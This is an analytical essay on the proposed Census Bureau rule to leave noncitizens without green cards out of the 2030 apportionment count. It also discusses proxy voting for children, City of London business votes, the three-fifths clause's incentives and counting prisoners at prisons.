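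About 38 million people file no federal income tax return, and The New Republic's *Trump Census Rule Change Could Leave Millions of Americans Uncounted* warns that the census could miss them. That is a worst case, because the quoted text doesn't tell the Bureau to leave out people without tax records, though it doesn't explain what evidence would replace those records.

Most of the nearly 150,000 comments filed by the 2 November 2026 deadline opposed the rule, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). A bipartisan group of 26 senators and 153 House Democrats opposed it, and 45 House Republicans supported it. Campaigners had urged people to comment, so the total is a poor guide to public opinion. By mid-November the Bureau had not issued a final rule. The Bureau must tell Congress by 1 April 2027 which topics the 2030 census will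 cover, and a new president could reverse the rule after taking office in January 2029.

### The argument from allegiance

The Constitution apportions seats by "the whole number of persons in each State", so the administration has to explain why that number should exclude millions of people living in a state. According to *Census Bureau Proposes Sweeping Changes to Decennial Count Amid Apportionment Debate* (2026), a summary by the training company Learn Laws, the administration argues that the founders chose "persons" over "citizens" mainly because of the three-fifths clause, but understood it to mean inhabitants, members of the political community who meant to stay. The administration argues that people without green cards are not inhabitants because they lack the necessary allegiance and the government's "durable permission" to settle.

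The main precedent is Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992), in which the Supreme Court let the Census Bureau count overseas Defense Department employees in their home states because "usual residence" could include allegiance or lasting ties to a place. That policy had moved a House seat from Massachusetts to Washington State.

Franklin shows the Bureau has wide discretion. But in that case the Bureau used ties to include people who were abroad, and it now wants to use them to exclude people who live in the country. The Court also wrote "allegiance *or* enduring tie" to a place, so a tie can be enough without allegiance. An engineer from India may spend more than ten years in Houston on temporary work visas while waiting for a green card, and would then have a stronger tie to Texas than many soldiers have to the state they named when they enlisted.

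Green cards are also a poor test of allegiance, because permanent residents can remain citizens of another country. A green card is better described as durable permission to stay, but refugees have that too. The government admits them to resettle, and the law requires them to apply for a green card after a year. A refugee who arrived in May 2029 would be left out of the 2030 count, while an immigrant who arrived the same day with a green card would be included.

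The rule also applies its own standard inconsistently, because it requires foreigners to have a lasting tie to the country but assigns citizens to a state based on where they spent 89 days of one winter.

### The argument from "whole number of persons"

Opponents argue that the amendment counts "persons" and excludes only "Indians not taxed", so its drafters knew how to leave a group out. House Oversight Democrats (2026) add that the 1929 apportionment law uses the same words, with the same single exception. They also point out that the original count included enslaved people, who were not citizens.

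The administration's account of the three-fifths clause may explain why the founders avoided "citizens" in 1787, but it doesn't explain why Congress avoided the word again in 1866. By then slavery had ended, and the Fourteenth Amendment, which set the new apportionment rule, also made the freedmen citizens. Congress could have apportioned seats by citizens and still counted the freedmen, but it considered that base and rejected it.

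The rest of Section 2 also poses a problem for the administration. The Reduction Clause refers to "male inhabitants" of a state who are twenty-one and "citizens of the United States", and the last phrase would have been unnecessary if all inhabitants had been citizens. The administration can answer that the noncitizen inhabitants are permanent residents, but no such status existed in 1866, when foreigners who settled in a state were simply residents.

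In 1866 the federal government placed almost no limits on immigration, so the drafters of the Fourteenth Amendment had little reason to think about people who were in the country unlawfully. This gives the administration its best argument for leaving them out of the count. In Federation for American Immigration Reform v. Klutznick (1980), a federal court said that such people "are clearly 'persons'", but the remark is not binding because the court dismissed the case for lack of standing. The argument does not apply to foreign students, refugees and workers with visas, whose presence is lawful.

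The count has followed the opponents' reading since 1790, and in Evenwel the Supreme Court gave considerable weight to settled practice. Over the past century, Congress has repeatedly turned down bills to leave noncitizens out, according to the ACLU (2026), which wants the Bureau to withdraw the proposal. The opponents have the stronger case, particularly on lawful residents, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether noncitizens can be left out.

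### The 2020 memorandum and Trump v. New York

The Supreme Court came close to answering this question in 2020. On 21 July, after most households had returned their census forms, President Trump issued a memorandum declaring that unauthorised immigrants should not count for apportionment. The Census Bureau would still count everyone, but the Commerce Secretary would give the President a second set of figures so that he could subtract unauthorised immigrants before reporting the totals to Congress.

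The memorandum also argued that states whose policies encourage people to enter illegally and hinder federal enforcement should not be rewarded with more seats. It cited an unnamed state, evidently California, with more than 2.2 million unauthorised residents, and said that counting them might give the state two or three more seats.

New York and other states sued, and a three-judge federal court ruled in September 2020 that the memorandum broke the laws governing the census and apportionment. In December the Supreme Court threw out that ruling by six votes to three in Trump v. New York. The majority said it was too early to decide because the government did not yet know how many people it could identify from its records, or whether any state would lose a seat as a result. The three dissenting justices would have held the plan unlawful. The Bureau did not produce the figures before Trump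 left office in January 2021, and President Biden revoked the memorandum on his first day.

The new proposal avoids some of these difficulties. It excludes people through the definition of usual residence rather than subtracting them after the count, and it comes more than three years before the census. A final rule would also settle which groups the Bureau would leave out. A state that sued would probably still have to show that it was likely to lose a seat or suffer another harm, such as a less accurate count.

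Some people who favour excluding noncitizens object to doing it through a Bureau rule. A commentary in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, argues that Congress should decide, because any new president could rewrite the rule and move the seats again. A statute would be more stable, but if "persons" in the Constitution includes everyone who lives in a state, excluding noncitizens would require a constitutional amendment.

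### How many seats would move

A state's share of the apportionment count falls only if its percentage of excluded residents is above the national average. If every state lost the same 5 percent of its count, no seats would move.

Most estimates cover only unauthorised immigrants. Pew Research Center's *How removing unauthorized immigrants from census statistics could affect House reapportionment* (2020) found that excluding them would move three House seats between states. Latina Lista's *From 1790 to 2030, the Census Counted Everyone* (2026) lists the states involved. *The political consequences of undocumented residents in the US census* (2025) used actual data from 1980 to 2020 instead of projections.

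A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump's Census Proposal Could Cut Seats From Red States* (2026), considered the broader group in the proposed rule. In *Tilting the Balance*, the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours less immigration, measures the effect of all immigrants, including many whom the rule would still count.

| Estimate | People left out | Seats that would change states |
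|---|---|---|
| Pew, July 2020 | Unauthorised immigrants | 3: California, Florida and Texas lose one each, and Alabama, Minnesota and Ohio gain one each |
| *The political consequences of undocumented residents*, February 2025 | Unauthorised immigrants | No more than 5 after any census |
| New York Times, September 2026 | Unauthorised immigrants and other noncitizens without green cards | Texas could lose one, and Republicans might not gain overall |
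| Center for Immigration Studies, before the 2020 census | All immigrants and their US-born minor children | 26 |
| Center for Immigration Studies, after the 2020 census | All immigrants | 17, or 22 with their US-born minor children |

The figures of 17 to 26 are of little use for judging the proposal, because they include naturalised citizens, green-card holders and, in two cases, children who are citizens by birth.

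By a rough estimate, California would lose one or two seats. In 2020 it had about 39.6 million of the 331.1 million people in the apportionment base, and 52 seats. Leaving out 3 million of its residents and 16.1 million people nationally would reduce its share from 12.0 to 11.6 percent, or about 50.5 seats. Eric McGhee of the Public Policy Institute of California said in KALW's *California could take major hit if Trump administration changes 2030 Census rules* (2026) that Texas and Florida are less exposed because they gain residents from other states, while California is losing them.

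The effect on the parties looks small. The states that would lose seats in Pew's analysis include two that usually vote Republican and one that votes Democratic. The 2025 study found that no more than two House seats would have shifted between the parties, according to the Associated Press' *Including people without legal status in census has had little impact* (2025). The three-fifths clause, by comparison, raised the South's share of the House from 38 to 46 percent.

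None of these estimates includes people who might avoid the census because of the rule. According to Latina Lista, about 5 percent of Hispanic residents went uncounted in 2020, roughly three times the 2010 rate, even though the form had no citizenship question. About 26 million people live with at least one unauthorised immigrant, and many of them are citizens whom the rule would count if their households replied. Challengers to the 2020 citizenship question used research by Matt Barreto, who thinks California would have lost two or three seats through undercounting alone if the question had been asked. If he is right, a question about legal status could shift as many seats as the exclusion itself.

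### Does counting noncitizens reward states for attracting them?

States do not control unauthorised immigrants the way slaveholders controlled the people they owned or prison departments control prisoners, which weakens the memorandum's claim about rewards. According to the Idaho State Journal's *Trump administration aims to exclude many noncitizens from the census*, the states handled immigration enforcement until 1882, when the federal government took over. A state can make itself more attractive to immigrants, for example by giving driving licences to people without legal status or refusing to help federal agents find them. But it cannot make them come, and those who do can leave for a better job elsewhere.

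The states that would lose seats also fit the claim badly. California has limited its cooperation with federal immigration agents, but Texas and Florida had both passed laws requiring local officials to cooperate before the 2020 census. On Pew's figures, each of the three states would have lost one seat. A rule meant to stop rewarding lenient states would penalise strict ones just as much, because it depends on how many people live in a state, regardless of why they came.

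The reward is also too uncertain to influence policy much. A state may fall only a few people short of another House seat, as New York did in 2020, but its officials can't know that until the count is over. The seat might then go to the other party. A slaveholder, by contrast, profited from enslaved people's labour every year, whatever happened to the apportionment.

The incentive argument works better for some visa holders. Employers who bring in foreign farmworkers choose where they will work, and public universities choose which foreign students to admit. But both have much stronger reasons than House seats for bringing people in.

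The federal government would have more influence over the count under the new rule than any state has now, because the administration running the census would also control when green cards are approved. The rule would include a person whose green card arrived by 1 April 2030 and exclude one whose application was still pending. Suppose 200,000 people in one state had applications pending on that date. Approving them a month earlier would raise the state's count by 200,000 without anyone moving, and delaying other approvals by a month would lower it.

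## When may one person cast or hold the vote of another?

Even if the Census Bureau leaves out most noncitizens, the count will still include more than 70 million children, along with prisoners and other people who cannot vote. Usually, all the voters in the place where these people are counted share the political weight they add. The law could instead let a named person, such as a parent, cast a proxy vote, meaning an extra ballot on the non-voter's behalf. Or it could assign an office, such as a child welfare agency, to look after the non-voter's interests without giving the office a vote.

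A ten-year-old in Ohio lives under two of these arrangements, though nobody casts a vote specifically on her behalf. She adds weight to the vote of every adult in her district, and public agencies must provide her with a school and step in if her parents neglect her.

### Virtual representation

People who defend sharing the weight among neighbours usually rely on virtual representation, the claim that legislators represent people who had no part in electing them because they share those people's interests or look after them. The idea became famous in 1765, when Parliament imposed a stamp tax on the American colonies, which elected none of its members. Thomas Whately, a British Treasury official, argued that nine-tenths of the people in Britain could not vote either, and that every member of Parliament represented both them and the colonists.

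Other defenders of the tax pointed out that Manchester and Birmingham elected no members of Parliament. James Otis of Massachusetts replied that those towns ought to have representatives too. Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, objected more precisely that voters and non-voters in Britain paid the same taxes, so a member who overtaxed the non-voters would also overtax the people who elected him. But a tax on Americans could lower British voters' own taxes.

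Cohen explains trusteeship using Edmund Burke's distinction between people's preferences and their interests. In 1792 Burke defended virtual representation, provided that the representative shared interests and sympathies with the people he spoke for. Burke also thought it could not last long without some actual representation to support it, and he wanted some Irish Catholics to have the vote.

American law has moved further from virtual representation, the idea that one group of citizens can look after the interests of all. In *Give Parents the Vote*, Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) count seven constitutional amendments since the Bill of Rights that expanded the right to vote in some way, and they read these as rejecting that idea. The country lowered the voting age during the Vietnam War because it was drafting eighteen-year-olds, and few people claimed they had become wiser. But some virtual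 representation is unavoidable, because infants cannot vote for themselves.

### Semi-citizenship

Cohen treats citizenship as a bundle of social, civil and political rights, plus the right to live in a country and move freely within it. Many people hold only some of these rights, and she calls them semi-citizens. She argues that every liberal democracy will have semi-citizens because it tries to follow conflicting principles. Administrators want to record everyone inside the borders, liberals want equal rights for all persons, and a democratic people has to decide who belongs to it. The census follows the administrators' principle, while voting rules follow the people's decision about who belongs.

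Her main argument for treating voting and representation as separate rights is that people who voted for a losing candidate still have a representative. This argument is weaker than it looks, because losing voters can help remove the winner at the next election. Legislators know this, so they have a reason to listen to those voters that they don't have for a prisoner who will never vote in the district.

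Cohen is more persuasive about why people lack the vote. States keep it from children and noncitizens because they think these groups have yet to develop the judgment or the ties that voting requires. States take it from people convicted of felonies because of a judgment about their character, and she thinks that kind of judgment is much more open to prejudice.

Cohen doesn't discuss enslaved people, whom the census counted even though they held almost none of the rights in her bundle. Being counted is a fact about a population, and it gives the person counted no right to demand anything.

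For children, she adopts the political theorist Ian Shapiro's division of responsibility between the state and parents. Both are fiduciaries, who must act for the child's benefit and not their own. The state is responsible for the child's basic interests, such as food, shelter and schooling, and parents are responsible for the child's best interests, including religion and personal values. Cohen doubts that giving older children the vote would change much.

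### Proxy votes for children

The demographer Paul Demeny discussed letting parents vote on behalf of their children in a 1986 article on how countries might raise low birth rates. The idea, often called Demeny voting, has had supporters as far apart politically as Cornel West and Vice President J.D. Vance. The law professors Kleinfeld and Sachs want American states to adopt it.

Kleinfeld and Sachs assume that one purpose of voting is to protect people's interests in proportion to their numbers, and that there will always be a voting age and some limit on which adults may vote. Child citizens belong to the political community because they live under its laws and have a claim to its protection. They also have their own interests, such as good schools and a smaller public debt. The only standard reason for keeping them from voting is that they are not yet competent. When children lack competence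 in other matters, the law lets a parent act for them, for example by consenting to surgery or suing in the child's name. Kleinfeld and Sachs conclude that parents should be able to vote on their children's behalf too.

The argument for giving parents a child's vote is that no other legal relationship carries such broad duties and powers. A parent decides what a child's interests are as well as how to pursue them, so the vote need not match the child's preference. The parent must already be a voter, which keeps the choice of government within the political community.

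A single parent with one child would get a ballot worth two votes. Two parents with one child would each get a ballot worth 1.5 votes, so they could vote differently. A mother who shares three children with her husband and has sole custody of a fourth would cast 3.5 votes: her own, one for the fourth child, and half a vote for each of the other three.

Parents who live with their children are about a quarter of American adults, but parents and children together are 42 percent of the population. If parents cast a proxy vote for every child, their share of the available votes would rise from about 25 to 42 percent.

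Proxy votes would also settle much of the dispute over whether districts should hold equal numbers of people or of eligible voters. In an example that Kleinfeld and Sachs adapt from the law professor Joseph Fishkin, two districts have 10,000 people each, with 4,000 children in one and 1,000 in the other. The first has 6,000 voters and the second has 9,000, so a vote in the first counts 1.5 times as much as a vote in the second. If parents cast a vote for each child, both districts would have 10,000 votes of equal weight.

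Parental proxy voting works only for children whose parents can vote. In Hidalgo County, Texas, where many adults are noncitizens, some citizen children would have no proxy and would still add weight to their neighbours' votes.

Kleinfeld and Sachs reply to sceptics that strangers already vote for children, since counting children gives more weight to every voter nearby. They say, for example, that Connecticut's 743,209 children earned the state an extra House seat in 2020, when its average seat represented 721,660 people. But the other states' children were counted too. Children make up about 21 percent of Connecticut's population, slightly less than the national figure, so its share of the House would have been about the same or a little higher if no state had counted them. The argument is stronger for districts within a state, where the number of children per voter can vary widely.

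### Objections to parent voting

Some critics expect parent voting to change little, because parents already vote in large numbers and politicians already court them. Kleinfeld and Sachs answer that politicians respond to additional votes. They argue that if guardians lost their own votes, policy would probably become less favourable to the people in their care, so giving guardians more votes should help. They are probably right that parents would get more attention, but it is less certain what parents would do with it, since they disagree about taxes, schools and most other things, and proxy votes would add weight to all of their opinions.

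A second worry is that parents would cast their children's votes in their own interest. Kleinfeld and Sachs point out that the law already trusts parents to choose a child's school, religion and medical treatment. But a court can overrule some of those decisions, as when a father refuses treatment his daughter needs. If he uses her vote to cut school spending so that his taxes fall, nobody will know, because the ballot is secret. This is a real defect, though the neighbours who now share the voting weight that comes from counting her have no duty towards her.

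People without children may also feel cheated. Supporters can answer that a family of six contains more people than a couple, and each person would count once. This is convincing if votes exist to protect interests in proportion to numbers, but someone who thinks a vote expresses a person's own judgment will still see a parent with two ballots. Jason Karlawish, who has written on voting by people with dementia, argues that citizens cannot delegate some duties, such as jury service. Kleinfeld and Sachs reply that, unlike elections, juries and armies don't exist to reflect everyone's interests in proportion.

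They would also let court-appointed guardians vote for adults whom a state bars from voting because of mental incapacity. As many as 15 million Americans may have dementia by 2050. Under the proposal, a nursing home or mental hospital could not vote for its residents, partly because only natural persons may vote and partly because an institution has a bureaucratic relationship with the people it cares for. Residents without a guardian would still depend on virtual representation.

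### Firms that appoint voters

The City of London, the financial district at the centre of the British capital, lets organisations with offices there appoint some of their workers as voters for its council, a role that Kleinfeld and Sachs would deny to organisations. It does so because it has about 600,000 workers but only about 8,600 residents, according to Democracy Club's *The ward lists of the City of London* (2024). In 2017 a councillor estimated that one ward had four residents, the same as its number of councillors. Business voters make up about two-thirds of the electorate, according to Wright's *Limited competition in City of London elections this year*.

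The *City of London (Ward Elections) Act 2002* (2002) sets the scale. A workforce of up to five brings one voter, and each further five workers bring another until the workforce reaches 50. After that, one more voter requires 50 more workers. The scale ignores remainders. For a workforce of n above 50,

voters = 10 + (n − 50)/50, rounded down.

| Workers in one office | Voters the firm may appoint | Workers per voter |
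|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 150 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 34 |
| 5,000 | 109 | 46 |

A firm with 150 workers can appoint 12 voters, ten for the first 50 workers and two for the other hundred. If it splits them evenly among three offices, it can appoint 30, because each office has its own right to appoint voters as long as the offices are not physically linked, according to BBC's *The City*. A large firm therefore gains few voters by hiring more people but can gain more by dividing its workforce. Rent and inconvenience presumably matter more to most firms than a few extra council votes.

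The appointed workers, not the firm, cast the votes. Each votes in secret and only once, and must normally have worked in the City for that firm throughout the previous year. The firm's power lies in choosing which 12 of its 150 workers will vote, and the other 138 have no guaranteed part in that choice.

The law requires a firm's appointments to reflect its workforce as far as is reasonably practicable, but the 2002 Act sets no penalty for ignoring this requirement. Owen's *Sexism in the City of London Voting System Revealed* reports that at one past election, women were 40 percent of Deloitte's City payroll and 13 percent of its voters. Prudential appointed only men to vote for its head office, where 48 percent of employees were women. These figures may not describe firms today, but they show that the requirement did not determine whom these firms appointed then.

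The columnist Tom Harwood defends the business vote in *However London votes today, not enough will change*. He argues that councillors elsewhere in London answer only to residents, who dislike noise and building work, while the City's councillors also answer to businesses and so have a reason to favour growth. This is a good argument that the business vote helps businesses. Workers share some of that interest, since growth can bring jobs, but a cleaner and a finance director may want different things from the council. The City's workers can also vote for a council where they live if they meet the usual rules, so they depend on this arrangement much less than a child depends on a parent.

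### Five tests

Each of these cases suggests a test of whether an arrangement serves the people it is supposed to represent. Dulany's objection makes shared interests important, because voters who are also harmed by a bad policy are less likely to support it. Cohen's comparison of children with felons adds the prospect of voting later. City workers can leave a firm that treats them badly. Parents and guardians have a legal duty that someone else can enforce. The firm that splits its offices suggests that a representative should not be able to gain votes by creating, acquiring or moving more of the people represented.

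The table applies the tests to parents with proxy votes, to City firms, to prisoners counted at the prison and to enslaved people under the three-fifths clause.

| Test | Children | City employees | Prisoners | Enslaved people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interests | Usually | In part | Rarely | No |
| Prospect of voting later | Yes, at eighteen | Most already vote at home | Usually, but elsewhere | Almost none |
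| Freedom to leave | No | Yes | No | No |
| Enforceable duty | For care, but not for how parents vote | Weak | For basic care, but not for representation | Almost none |
| No power to create more | Parents can, at great cost | Firms can, by hiring or splitting offices | The state can, by imprisoning or transferring people | Owners could, through births and purchases |

None of the groups passes all five tests, and some tests matter more for one group than for another. Young children can't leave home, so their protection depends on their parents' affection and legal duties, and on the children taking over their own votes at eighteen. An adult with advanced dementia will probably never vote again, so the guardian's duty matters even more.

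The prospect of voting later is not enough to justify letting neighbours vote on a prisoner's behalf. Most prisoners will regain the vote, but a man from Baltimore held in western Maryland will cast his in Baltimore, so the legislator for the prison's district can ignore him without losing his vote. Courts can't require the prison's neighbours to consider him when they vote, though they can order the prison to provide medical care. It is better to count him at home, where he shares more interests with the voters and will later vote himself.

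The case of enslaved people meets none of the tests. Even the legal protection against masters that Madison cited in Federalist 54 was hard to enforce, because southern courts generally refused to hear enslaved people's testimony against white people.

The test about creating more people protects other voters as well as the people represented. If parents could vote for their children, having a child would bring them an extra vote, and that may have been part of the attraction in Demeny's article on raising birth rates. But a middle-income American family spends about $285,000 raising a child to eighteen, by an estimate that Kleinfeld and Sachs cite, and the extra vote lasts only until then, so hardly anyone would have a child to get it. This cost is the main protection for other voters, and they would lose it if a controller could create more people cheaply, as a firm might be able to do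 with digital minds.

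## Did counting controlled people give their controllers a reason to hold more of them?

Several delegates to the Constitutional Convention predicted that counting enslaved people would give slaveholders a reason to hold more of them. On 11 July 1787 Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania said he could never agree to encourage the slave trade by giving states representation for their slaves. By 8 August the draft constitution barred Congress from banning slave imports, and Rufus King of Massachusetts said that day that he could not accept unlimited imports if the new arrivals also counted toward representation. Morris then returned to the point, in a speech that Teaching American History reprints. He said that a Georgian or South Carolinian who seized people in Africa would have more votes than a Pennsylvanian who was horrified by the practice, and that the southern states would be encouraged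 to import slaves by "an assurance of having their votes in the national government increased".

Roger Sherman of Connecticut replied that the Constitution would represent the free people of the South according to the taxes they paid, and that slaves were included only in the estimate of those taxes. This didn't address Morris's objection, since a state that imported slaves would still raise its estimate and therefore its number of seats.

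The argument resumed on 21 August, when John Dickinson of Delaware proposed capping the number of House members a large state could have. Madison's *Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787* records that he did so partly because he thought unlimited seats would encourage slave imports. A state at the cap would have gained no seats by importing more people, but Dickinson withdrew his motion. Luther Martin of Maryland then proposed letting Congress ban or tax the trade. He said that leaving it alone would encourage it, because five slaves counted as three freemen. John Rutledge of South Carolina answered that he did not see how the section on imports could encourage them. Strictly speaking he was right, because that section only kept Congress from interfering. Martin was objecting to the encouragement created by the ratio, which the Convention had already accepted.

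Martin left the Convention early and opposed the Constitution. In *Genuine Information V* (1788), he told Maryland's legislature that counting slaves for taxes tended to discourage slavery, while counting them for seats made it "the interest of the States to continue that infamous traffic". He was describing the incentive for states, not for individual slaveholders.

### What one more person was worth

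From 1793 each House seat represented 33,000 counted people. An enslaved person counted as three-fifths, so each additional one added 0.6/33,000, or 1/55,000, of a seat. The table shows what larger numbers of enslaved people would have added if everyone had survived and stayed in one state. The figures in the last two rows come from Concannon Smith's *The Black Vomit in Charleston* for South Carolina and the historian Andy Cabot's *Why may not our country be enriched by that lucrative traffic?* for the whole country.

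| Enslaved people added | Added to the count | Seats at 33,000 people each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1/55,000 |
| 100, a large plantation | 60 | 1/550 |
| 75,000, South Carolina's imports after it reopened the trade in 1803 | 45,000 | 1.4 |
| 170,000, all imports from 1783 to 1807 | 102,000 | 3.1 |

Even a planter willing to pay $100,000 of his own money to give his state another House member would have had reason to pay only $1.82 more for one enslaved person on that account. The Constitution let Congress tax each imported person at up to ten dollars, and a tax at the full rate would have outweighed this motive several times over. Every voter in the state shared the gain, including those who had bought nobody, so the planter could leave the buying to others. If he bought from a neighbour, the state's count didn't change, and if he bought from another southern state, the South as a whole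 gained nothing.

A state's politicians could think about tens of thousands of people at once, but even for them importing slaves was an inefficient way to win seats, since three free settlers added as much to the state's count as five slaves. George Mason of Virginia told the Convention that slavery kept white immigrants away. If he was right, a state that imported slaves could have ended up with fewer seats than one that attracted free labourers. The later growth of the northern states, which drew most of the immigrants from Europe, is some evidence for his view.

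The table leaves out children born later, who mattered more in the long run. By 1860 there were about 3.9 million enslaved people, far more than traders had ever brought to the country. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut said in 1787 that in Virginia and Maryland it was already cheaper to raise slaves than to import them. Births therefore added to Virginia's count whether or not owners were thinking about representation in Congress.

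### The slave trade until 1808

The southern states stopped importing slaves after the Constitution took effect, which suggests that gaining seats was not a strong motive. In late 1788, after nine states had ratified the Constitution, South Carolina's House of Representatives voted for a five-year ban. According to Cabot, the House wanted to stop planters in the interior from buying slaves on credit and worsening a debt crisis. By 1803 every state had closed its foreign slave trade (Morgan 2025, *Final Controversies over the US Slave Trade, 1803–1807*).

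The Convention's vote on the slave trade doesn't fit a contest over seats either. A committee had proposed that Congress should have no power to ban slave imports until 1800. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina moved to change the date to 1808, and the motion passed by seven states to four. New Hampshire, Massachusetts and Connecticut voted for it, which gave the South eight more years to import people who would count towards southern seats. Virginia, which had more slaves than any other state, voted against it.

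Teaching American History's *Constitutional Convention* collects other reasons that delegates gave in the debate over the slave trade. Pinckney said Virginia would gain from a ban on importing slaves because it had more slaves than it wanted and their price would rise. Rutledge told the northern states that more slaves would mean more goods for their ships to carry. Morris suggested sending the slave trade, export taxes and shipping laws to one committee so that North and South could strike a bargain. The New Englanders seem to have cared more about shipping than about the seats that importing more slaves might bring the South.

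South Carolina reopened its slave trade in December 1803, and about 75,000 enslaved people arrived before Congress closed it again. This is the best case before the 1850s for a motive to gain House seats, because a legislature made the decision and the numbers were large. Morgan links the decision to the Louisiana Purchase, which opened a large area to planters and made Charleston a likely depot for supplying Natchez and New Orleans. But people sold on to those places did not add to South Carolina's count. Those who went to a territory added to no state's count, since territories had no voting members in the House until they became states. A legislature trying to win seats for South Carolina at the next census would have tried to keep them in the state.

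Shugerman (2002), in *The Louisiana purchase and South Carolina's reopening of the slave trade*, comes closest to Martin's prediction. He agrees that the purchase drove the decision to reopen the trade, but argues that South Carolina's politicians gave up immediate financial and electoral interests for more distant benefits to the South. Those benefits could include more southern members of Congress once slaveholders settled Louisiana, as well as a larger market and a larger region with an interest in protecting slavery. Gaining seats may therefore have been a motive, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

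Monticello's *Virtual Fellow's Forum with Andrew J. B. Fagal* adds a legal reason for South Carolina to repeal its ban on the slave trade. An 1803 act made it a federal crime to violate a state's ban, and the Jefferson administration stepped up prosecutions that year. Repeal would let South Carolina escape the act.

Demand for labour is enough to explain why planters bought enslaved people, and representation is at most a secondary reason why the legislature let them. The end of the trade also suggests that representation was secondary. Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed, although the three-fifths clause had given the South extra members who could have resisted. Cabot finds that both sides had argued about the trade mainly in terms of commerce and how far the federal government could regulate it.

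### New slave states

Settlers from the southern states could also extend slavery to new land. The textbook chapter *The Domestic Slave Trade* reports that the number of slave states rose from eight in 1800 to fifteen in 1850. Federalists in New England expected this from the start. The Boston Federalist George Cabot wrote that if the three-fifths ratio applied in new states carved out of Louisiana, his region's influence "must be diminished". Rael reports that some opponents wanted to deny new states the use of the ratio.

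Moving enslaved people west did little by itself to increase the South's share of the House. When an owner took 100 people from Virginia to Missouri, Virginia's apportionment count fell by 60 and Missouri's rose by 60. The South gained House seats from expansion only if western land led to more births, more imports or more free settlers than the South would otherwise have had, or if a territory that would have become a free state became a slave state instead.

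A new slave state was a more certain gain for the South in the Senate than in the House. In the 1820s, Congress used a ratio of 40,000 people per House seat. If a new state had 56,000 free people and 10,000 slaves, counting three-fifths of the slaves would have added 6,000 people, or 0.15 of a seat. The same state would have had two senators however many slaves it held, and they would probably have voted with the South. *The Constitutional Legacy of Slavery* points out that until 1850 there were nearly always as many slave states as free states, and briefly more in the 1840s. Southern politicians therefore had a strong political reason to want new slave states, but most of it came from the equal vote in the Senate and would have existed without the three-fifths clause.

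The clause had more effect on the northerners who resisted slavery's expansion, since each new slave state would send extra members to the House. It also gave the South extra votes there, which probably decided the House vote of 2 March 1820 to drop the antislavery condition on Missouri's admission. The people who moved to Missouri with their slaves mostly wanted land. The cotton boom, which carried slavery south and west from the old tobacco and rice districts, is enough to explain why they went.

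### Reopening the trade for the sake of seats

By the 1850s the South was losing ground in the House, and some southerners began to use Martin's argument to recommend importing more slaves. In December 1858 the newspaper editor Leonidas Spratt, in *Speech upon the Foreign Slave Trade*, told South Carolina's legislature that reopening the African trade was the South's only road to political power. Every slave who came, he said, would bring "a direct increase of representation in the national legislature". He put this argument first, before arguing that cheap labour would revive Charleston's trade and that lower slave prices would keep more white men loyal to slavery by letting them own slaves.

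Spratt's own figures show that the plan could achieve little. He said that the North gained at least 300,000 people a year from abroad. Matching that gain with slaves, each counted as three-fifths of a person, would have taken 500,000 a year, more than the 400,000 Africans he said had ever come to the country.

Spratt's partial answer was that slaves would attract masters. The South had 3.5 million slaves and 6 million free people, so he reasoned that each new slave would support about 1.7 more free people. If that ratio had held, importing 130,000 slaves a year would have been enough. But that is about seven times the rate at which South Carolina imported people after 1803, and there was no reason to expect Europeans to come. Spratt said that they avoided competing with slave labour, and thought they would come only if slaves were cheap enough that they could direct the work of others.

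Governor James Adams of South Carolina had made a similar case to the legislature, but he argued mainly that planters could not meet the demand for cotton without more workers, and that high prices would encourage rival growers abroad. Adger's *A Review of Reports to the Legislature of S.C.* (1858) lists restoring the South to "an equality of power" in the federal government among Adams's further reasons. Adger, who defended slavery as just and good for both races, regretted that anyone had raised the question because it would divide southerners.

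Some politicians wanted more slaves in order to win seats, but Congress never lifted the ban on importing them. When the seceding states wrote their own constitution in 1861, they kept the three-fifths ratio and banned slave imports from Africa.

### Why prisons went to the countryside

Since the census counts prisoners at the prison, a legislator might want a prison in the district because it adds people to the count, or might vote for longer sentences to keep it full. A state as a whole gains almost nothing this way, because places with prisons benefit at the expense of the rest of the state.

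The number of state prisons grew from fewer than 600 in 1974 to almost 1,000 in 2019, according to Herzig, and most of the new ones went to rural towns. Almost two-thirds of state prisoners are now at least 100 miles from home. The prisons' locations show which places gained population, but a legislature that wanted to create rural jobs would have chosen the same places.

The timing of the prison boom is inconclusive. The census has always counted people where they live, so that rule alone can't explain a boom that began in the 1970s. But prisoners had little effect on where states drew district lines until 1964, when the Supreme Court required districts of equal population, and the boom followed about a decade later. Herzig attributes the rise in imprisonment to the war on drugs and "tough on crime" policies, which don't depend on how states draw districts. She also notes that ordinary people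 could not easily analyse the distortion until the 2010 redistricting. Residents of prison towns are therefore unlikely to have lobbied for prisons to gain voting weight, though professional mapmakers could have understood the advantage earlier.

A 2021 Brennan Center article cites an estimate that one Texas state House district would lose 21,112 residents if the count left out its prisoners, making it 12.59 percent smaller than the average district. Counting them therefore gives the area about an eighth of a seat. The district's member still has only one vote in the legislature, but has fewer other residents to answer to, and counting prisoners may let a shrinking region keep a district it would otherwise lose. The prisons also pay monthly wages to people who can vote.

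A party could add up such fractions across a state. The Texas Civil Rights Project estimated that Harris County, which includes Houston, and Dallas County would each probably have one more seat in the 150-member House if the state counted prisoners at home. But Herzig's simulations of eleven other maps and states found only small party effects, which would have given a party little reason to build prisons or fill them.

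### Votes for longer sentences

Legislators with prisons in their districts may vote for longer sentences because these keep the prisons full, which protects jobs and adds to the count. Rural voters also lean conservative and may want harsher punishment whether or not there is a prison nearby. If these legislators vote more harshly than others, that would therefore be weak evidence that the counting rule influences them. Even a comparison with similar districts that have no prison would not rule out jobs as an explanation.

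Votes in New York and Maryland could help show whether legislators from prison districts backed longer sentences to gain population or to protect jobs. Both states stopped counting most prisoners at the prison when they drew legislative districts after the 2010 census, but the prisons kept employing people from the same towns. If the motive was population, these legislators' support for longer sentences should have fallen after the change, compared with that of legislators from similar districts in states that kept the old rule. If the motive was jobs, their votes should have stayed the same. The comparison would also have to allow for the general fall in support for long sentences over those years.

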